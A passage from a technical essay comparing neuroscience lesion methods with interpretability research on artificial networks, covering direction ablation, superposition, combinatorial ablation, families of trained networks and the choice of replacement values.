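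Oskin then removed the direction that carried this distinction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that contributed to it. This did 148 times as much harm as removing a random direction, and the harm was greater at function words. For a second feature, which marked sentence boundaries, removing the direction did 228 times as much harm as removing a random one. Oskin concludes that researchers who remove only single units from such a network will systematically understate importance.

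The ratios don't establish how much the features matter in absolute terms. If removing a random direction raises the loss by 0.0001 nats, 148 times that is only about 0.015. A random direction is also an easy comparison, because the layer's output has 768 dimensions and a random direction carries on average 1/768 of the variation in activity. A direction with 10% of the variation would carry 77 times as much, and removing it might do more harm regardless of what it represented. A stricter test would compare each feature with directions that carry as much variation as it does.

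Oskin started from units with readable meanings. Other researchers adjust a direction until a change along it alters the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can find a direction the model does not use.

Suppose a layer has two units, x and y, and only y affects the output. On one input, x is 4 and y is 0. On another, both are 0. While running the second input, a researcher sets the sum x + y to 4, its value on the first input, and leaves the difference x − y at 0, so both units become 2. The output changes because y has changed, although y never varies when the model runs normally. If the researcher had instead copied both units' values from the first input, y would have stayed at 0 and the output would not have changed.

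Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied, in a layer that seemed to contribute almost nothing to the answer. They suggest that the same effect could explain why researchers can change a fact in a language model by editing a layer that does not store it. They also found a direction that the model did appear to use, in the running total that passes between layers. Their evidence for this included the change in the output, earlier work on the circuit that had indicated where to look, and further experiments on the model's internal steps.

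Neuroscientists often choose the directions along which activity varies most. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) examines when this method can fail in recurrent networks, where units feed activity back into the network and it develops over time. Each network received a number and had to output it after a delay. Networks with small weights held the number in one persistent pattern, which both varied most and drove the output. Networks with low total activity passed the number through a chain of directions and amplified it along the way.

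In a simplified example, a signal passes through three directions in turn, with a size of 0.01 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 1 in the third, which determines the output. The third direction accounts for 99% of the variation. But adding 0.01 to the signal at the first step doubles the output, while adding the same amount at the last step changes it by only 1%. A researcher who kept only the direction with the most variation would discard the most influential one.

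Standard training tends to favour small weights, so this mismatch may be less common in artificial networks than in brains, which have to limit their energy use. Qian and Pehlevan cite evidence of it in the premotor cortex, where directions with little variation have an outsized effect on behaviour. In their analysis, the networks with the lowest activity were also the most sensitive to noise, so noise limits how far a brain can reduce its activity. The analysis covers small recurrent networks, so it is only a reason for caution about language models.

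### Population codes and superposition

Most of the signals in Oskin's logical units had no single readable meaning, as one would expect from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own unit. Superposition is easy to confuse with population coding because both can spread a signal over many units. But a population code uses many neurons for one quantity because each neuron is noisy, while in superposition the features share units because there are too few to go around.

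Artificial networks usually run without internal noise, so the same input always produces the same activity, and a hundred units that carry the same signal are no more precise than one. Averaging out noise therefore cannot explain why a network spreads a signal across many units, unless it was trained with noise, such as dropout.

Suppose a layer represents three features with two units, in directions 120 degrees apart. Feature 1 sets the units to 1 and 0, feature 2 sets them to −0.5 and 0.87, and feature 3 sets them to −0.5 and −0.87. The next layer measures how well the activity matches each direction.

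| Feature present | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after the second unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

With both units, the highest reading always identifies the feature. Without the second unit, the network still recognises feature 1 perfectly but cannot tell features 2 and 3 apart. The arrangement also depends on features rarely occurring together, because if all three are present, their contributions cancel and every reading is 0.

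In a larger layer, each feature can use many units, so losing one does less damage. The pattern of damage should still differ from that in a population code. If 100 independent noisy neurons encode one quantity, losing one raises the variance of their average by about 1% and doesn't affect other quantities unless the neuron helps encode them too. Under superposition, losing a unit should cause small errors in many unrelated features, with the largest errors in those that relied on it most. These errors would also be the same each time the input was repeated.

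An experimenter who measures only one behaviour could see a negligible effect in both cases. Measuring many behaviours separately would help distinguish them. The image classifiers described earlier fit superposition better, because removing one unit barely changed average accuracy but could badly affect a few classes. That result alone does not establish superposition, because removing a unit devoted to those classes would have the same effect.

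### Removing many parts together

When researchers remove several components at once, the results are easier to compare in an artificial network than in an animal, which may learn or recover between tests. Researchers can test any number of combinations on exactly the same network.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, studied a network that had learned facts about 350 animals. The activity of a layer of 24 units determined which of 36 kinds of fact the network produced, such as an animal's category. The researchers removed every possible combination of these units, about 16.8 million in all, and measured the network's accuracy on each kind of fact for each combination.

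They then asked which units are likely to be present when the network succeeds. They gave each combination a weight of

p / (1 − p)

where p is the network's accuracy with that combination. A combination with 95% accuracy therefore has 19 times the weight of one with 50%. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form the ablation-mask distribution.

For example, suppose a network has two units, A and B, and its accuracy is 95% when it works and 5% when it fails.

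| Arrangement | Chance that A is present, given success |
|---|---|
| A makes no difference | 50% |
| Either A or B is enough | 67% |
| Both are needed | 99% |
| A prevents success | Under 1% |

Removing A alone would have no effect in either of the first two arrangements, but the distribution tells them apart.

In the real network, a unit's activity was only a rough guide to its importance, and many highly active units mattered little. Nam and colleagues also measured how well the pattern of missing units identified the task. Given only that a damaged network succeeded at one of the 36 tasks, learning whether one particular unit was present reduces uncertainty about which task it was by about 4.2%, while learning the whole pattern reduces it by 82.6% on average.

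They interpret this contrast as evidence that the network relies on ensembles of units. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the units work only in combination. Twenty-four contributions of about 4.2% add up to about 101%, so the whole pattern carries no more information than the sum of its parts. Dependencies between units were also weak, accounting for under 5% of the uncertainty about which units were present, compared with 13% in the two-unit example where either unit is enough. The units therefore seem closer to making small, separate contributions than to duplicating one another.

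Testing every combination took nearly 100 hours of processor time, and each extra unit doubles the number of combinations, so a layer of 34 units would take about 100,000 hours. Nam and colleagues trained a second network to sample combinations in proportion to their weights, which gave a close approximation using about 1% of the computation. But this sampler also becomes harder to train as the number of units grows.

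Researchers studying large networks therefore need some guide to which combinations to test. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, took one from research on the retina, where a cell's role depends on its effect on later cells as well as on what activates it. In an image classifier, a channel is a set of units that detect the same feature in different places. The researchers estimated how much each channel contributed to the classifier's answer for each image, then grouped channels that tended to contribute together.

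Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from these groups, greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise black widow spiders but left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, the researchers needed fewer removals to disable a class when they grouped channels by contribution rather than by activity. However, the method misses silent backups because it measures contributions in the intact network, where those backups contribute nothing.

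Researchers can also remove large blocks of units. When Oskin removed the logical units from one layer at a time, the increases in loss added up to about 3.5 nats, most of it from the first layer. Removing them from every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, which suggests that the later layers could partly compensate for one another. However, removing the same number of ordinary units at random from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint increase was not specific to the logical units.

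### Comparing families of networks

The simulations of the pyloric rhythm suggested that researchers should study many working circuits instead of one. For artificial networks, this means training many on the same task from different random starting weights. A finding about one language model applies to every exact copy of it, which has no parallel among animals, but researchers need to study many networks to generalise to models trained separately.

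*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) examines a family of 20 recurrent networks, each with 100 neurons, that switched between four rhythms. The networks switched by changing which neurons were most active, how active the neurons were on average, and how the neurons' rhythms lined up, and the mix of these mechanisms varied from one network to another. Other features were more consistent, including a largely separate group of neurons for the slowest rhythm. Many neurons shared in producing the slow rhythms, while a few dominated the fast ones, so causation can be diffuse for one output and concentrated for another in the same network.

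Huang and colleagues studied what makes such solutions more or less alike. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering the latest signal on several channels, and stopped training each one at a similar level of error. They then compared the networks' weights, how their activity changed over time, and their errors on trials longer than those in training.

| As this increases | Activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
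|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| How much training reshapes the network's features | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Size of the network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Pressure towards sparse or simple weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row supports the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024. It holds that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble one another. The result also suggests looking for shared mechanisms in activity, since networks with increasingly different weights had increasingly similar activity.

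Huang and colleagues found this effect of size when they adjusted the training so that larger networks reshaped their features as much as smaller ones did. In ordinary training, a larger network may rely more on the random features it started with, which can make its activity less like that of other networks. We therefore cannot assume that large language models trained in the usual way will converge on one mechanism.

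*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the principle. It proves that, for minimal networks with certain common types of unit, solutions to hard tasks are related by a simple linear transformation. A network that keeps working after losing many of its parts is presumably not minimal, so the proof may not cover the networks in which causation is most diffuse.

A task may have other solutions even when every network trained on it finds the same one. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks to add up one of two inputs while ignoring the other. All 40 found essentially the same solution, in which activity moved along a line of nearly stable states. They then trained another network, penalizing activity that could be used to predict an earlier network's activity. This network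 learned the task with oscillating activity instead. Across the tasks they studied, such alternatives sometimes outperformed the standard solution in conditions outside the training range.

Forty matching networks therefore show what ordinary training tends to produce, but not what the task requires. The same limit applies to Huang and colleagues' advice to use harder tasks, larger networks and regularisation when looking for common mechanisms. These choices make networks more alike, but the mechanism they share may still differ from a brain's. All these studies used small recurrent networks, and training hundreds of large language models for the same purpose would be far more expensive.

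### Testing under changed conditions

Changing the conditions can distinguish degenerate parts from redundant ones, but Paclet and Duprat describe how the wrong test can hide a difference. Researchers long believed that cutting the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's hemispheres, had no effect on behaviour. They found deficits only when they tested each hemisphere separately.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this kind of test to families of 400 networks. In one task, a network received two pulses and had to wait the same interval before producing a third. All the networks performed well on the training intervals, which lasted 20 to 50 time steps. With longer intervals, some produced their answer before the second pulse arrived, and others had settled into a repeating cycle. Turner and colleagues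 traced these failures to different internal methods and found that the 400 networks used only a few of them.

Networks can also have similar internal activity but behave differently in new conditions. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training that reshaped the networks' features more strongly made their activity more similar but their errors on longer trials more varied. Comparing networks' activity on familiar inputs therefore can't replace testing them on new ones.

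These experiments compared whole networks, but researchers could also apply the test within one. Suppose two attention heads can each complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head copies whichever name has appeared only once, and the other copies whichever name came first. Removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, so they look redundant. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", the first head still favours "Mary", but the second favours "John".

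With complete access to the network, researchers can also sometimes establish redundancy from the weights alone. If two units in the same layer have identical incoming weights, they will have identical activity on every possible input, and if their outgoing weights also match, they are fully interchangeable. But most overlapping parts of artificial networks are not exact copies, and for those a claim of redundancy remains as provisional as it is in animals.

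### Choosing a replacement value

The advice to keep perturbations within the natural range carries over to artificial networks. Their later parts may also respond abnormally to unfamiliar input, because training adjusts their weights only for activity that occurs during training.

The natural range is easier to measure in an artificial network, but researchers still have to choose what to replace a component with. Suppose plural and singular sentences are equally common, and a unit's activity is 12 for plural sentences and 8 for singular ones. A later unit subtracts 10, and a positive result indicates plural while a negative one indicates singular.

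| Replacement | Result for a plural sentence | Result for a singular sentence | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | None |
| Zero | −10 | −10 | Removes the information and the steady activity |
| Average value | 0 | 0 | Removes only the information |
| Value from the opposite kind of sentence | −2 | +2 | Replaces the information with false information |

Zeroing makes the network treat every sentence as strongly singular, mostly because the later unit loses the steady activity it depends on. This is probably why zeroing made one group of neurons look important in Yavuz's test on capital cities.

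The same issue affects Oskin's result. Removing a direction sets the activity along it to zero, so part of the 148-fold loss could come from losing a steady level of activity rather than the distinction between words. Replacing the activity along that direction with its average would test this.

The average avoids that problem, but it may also be unnatural, since the unit in the example is never at 10. Resampling, which uses a value from another input, avoids this but can still create an unnatural combination. If two units are always both at 12 or both at 8, resampling only one can leave the pair at 12 and 8. Taking both values from the same input keeps the pair consistent, though it may still conflict with the rest of the network.

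Setting units to zero is sometimes a natural choice. In the network that Nam and colleagues studied, activity in the layer ranged from 0 to 1, and the network was trained to produce no facts when the whole layer was at zero. Zeroing units was therefore less disruptive there than it might be in a language model.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions push activity outside its natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as in the example of x and y. Whether an intervention is misleading can also depend on the claim, since showing what a network could do may not show what it normally does.

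*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to tell whether moving a network's activity outside its natural range is harmful. This is difficult partly because researchers do not know in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Measuring the size of the change is not enough, because a large change can be harmless and a small one can activate an unused pathway.

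### Does the analogy add only vocabulary?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still doubt that neuroscience contributed much to them. Researchers found backup heads by removing heads, and work on language models had itself given them reasons to study directions. Calling an effect degeneracy does not explain it. Paclet and Duprat describe how, even in neuroscience, one laboratory reported disparate settings in pyloric circuits in 2004 and had adopted the term "degeneracy" for such results by 2021.

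In 2021, Powell and colleagues tested the two crab circuits with a hormone and used artificial currents to show that the hormone acted on the same current in the same neuron in both. The circuits' different responses therefore had to come from differences in how they worked. The 2004 simulations could not have established this because they tested each circuit under only one condition.

The sceptic is probably right about where many interpretability methods came from. But neuroscience has also produced plausible inferences that later experiments overturned or qualified, including those drawn from the supposedly harmless cut through the corpus callosum and from the early null result in LIP. These cases give researchers specific reasons to distrust a null result and ways to check it. The method that Melander and colleagues adapted from retinal research is a more direct contribution, because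 it outperformed a method based on activity alone.

| Strategy | Condition for using it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on directions | Separate evidence that the model normally uses the direction | Carries over, with more precise control than in brains |
| Remove many parts together | Few enough parts to test fully, or a good way to choose combinations | Carries over best, because researchers can repeat removals exactly |
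| Compare families of networks | Enough separately trained networks, including some that training would not normally produce | Works for small recurrent networks, but is expensive for large language models |
| Test under changed conditions | New conditions that affect whatever differs between the alternatives | Carries over, with the clearest results so far from comparisons between whole networks |
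| Keep perturbations natural | A replacement value that suits the question, in a combination that could occur | Carries over as a caution, but no single replacement value is always right |
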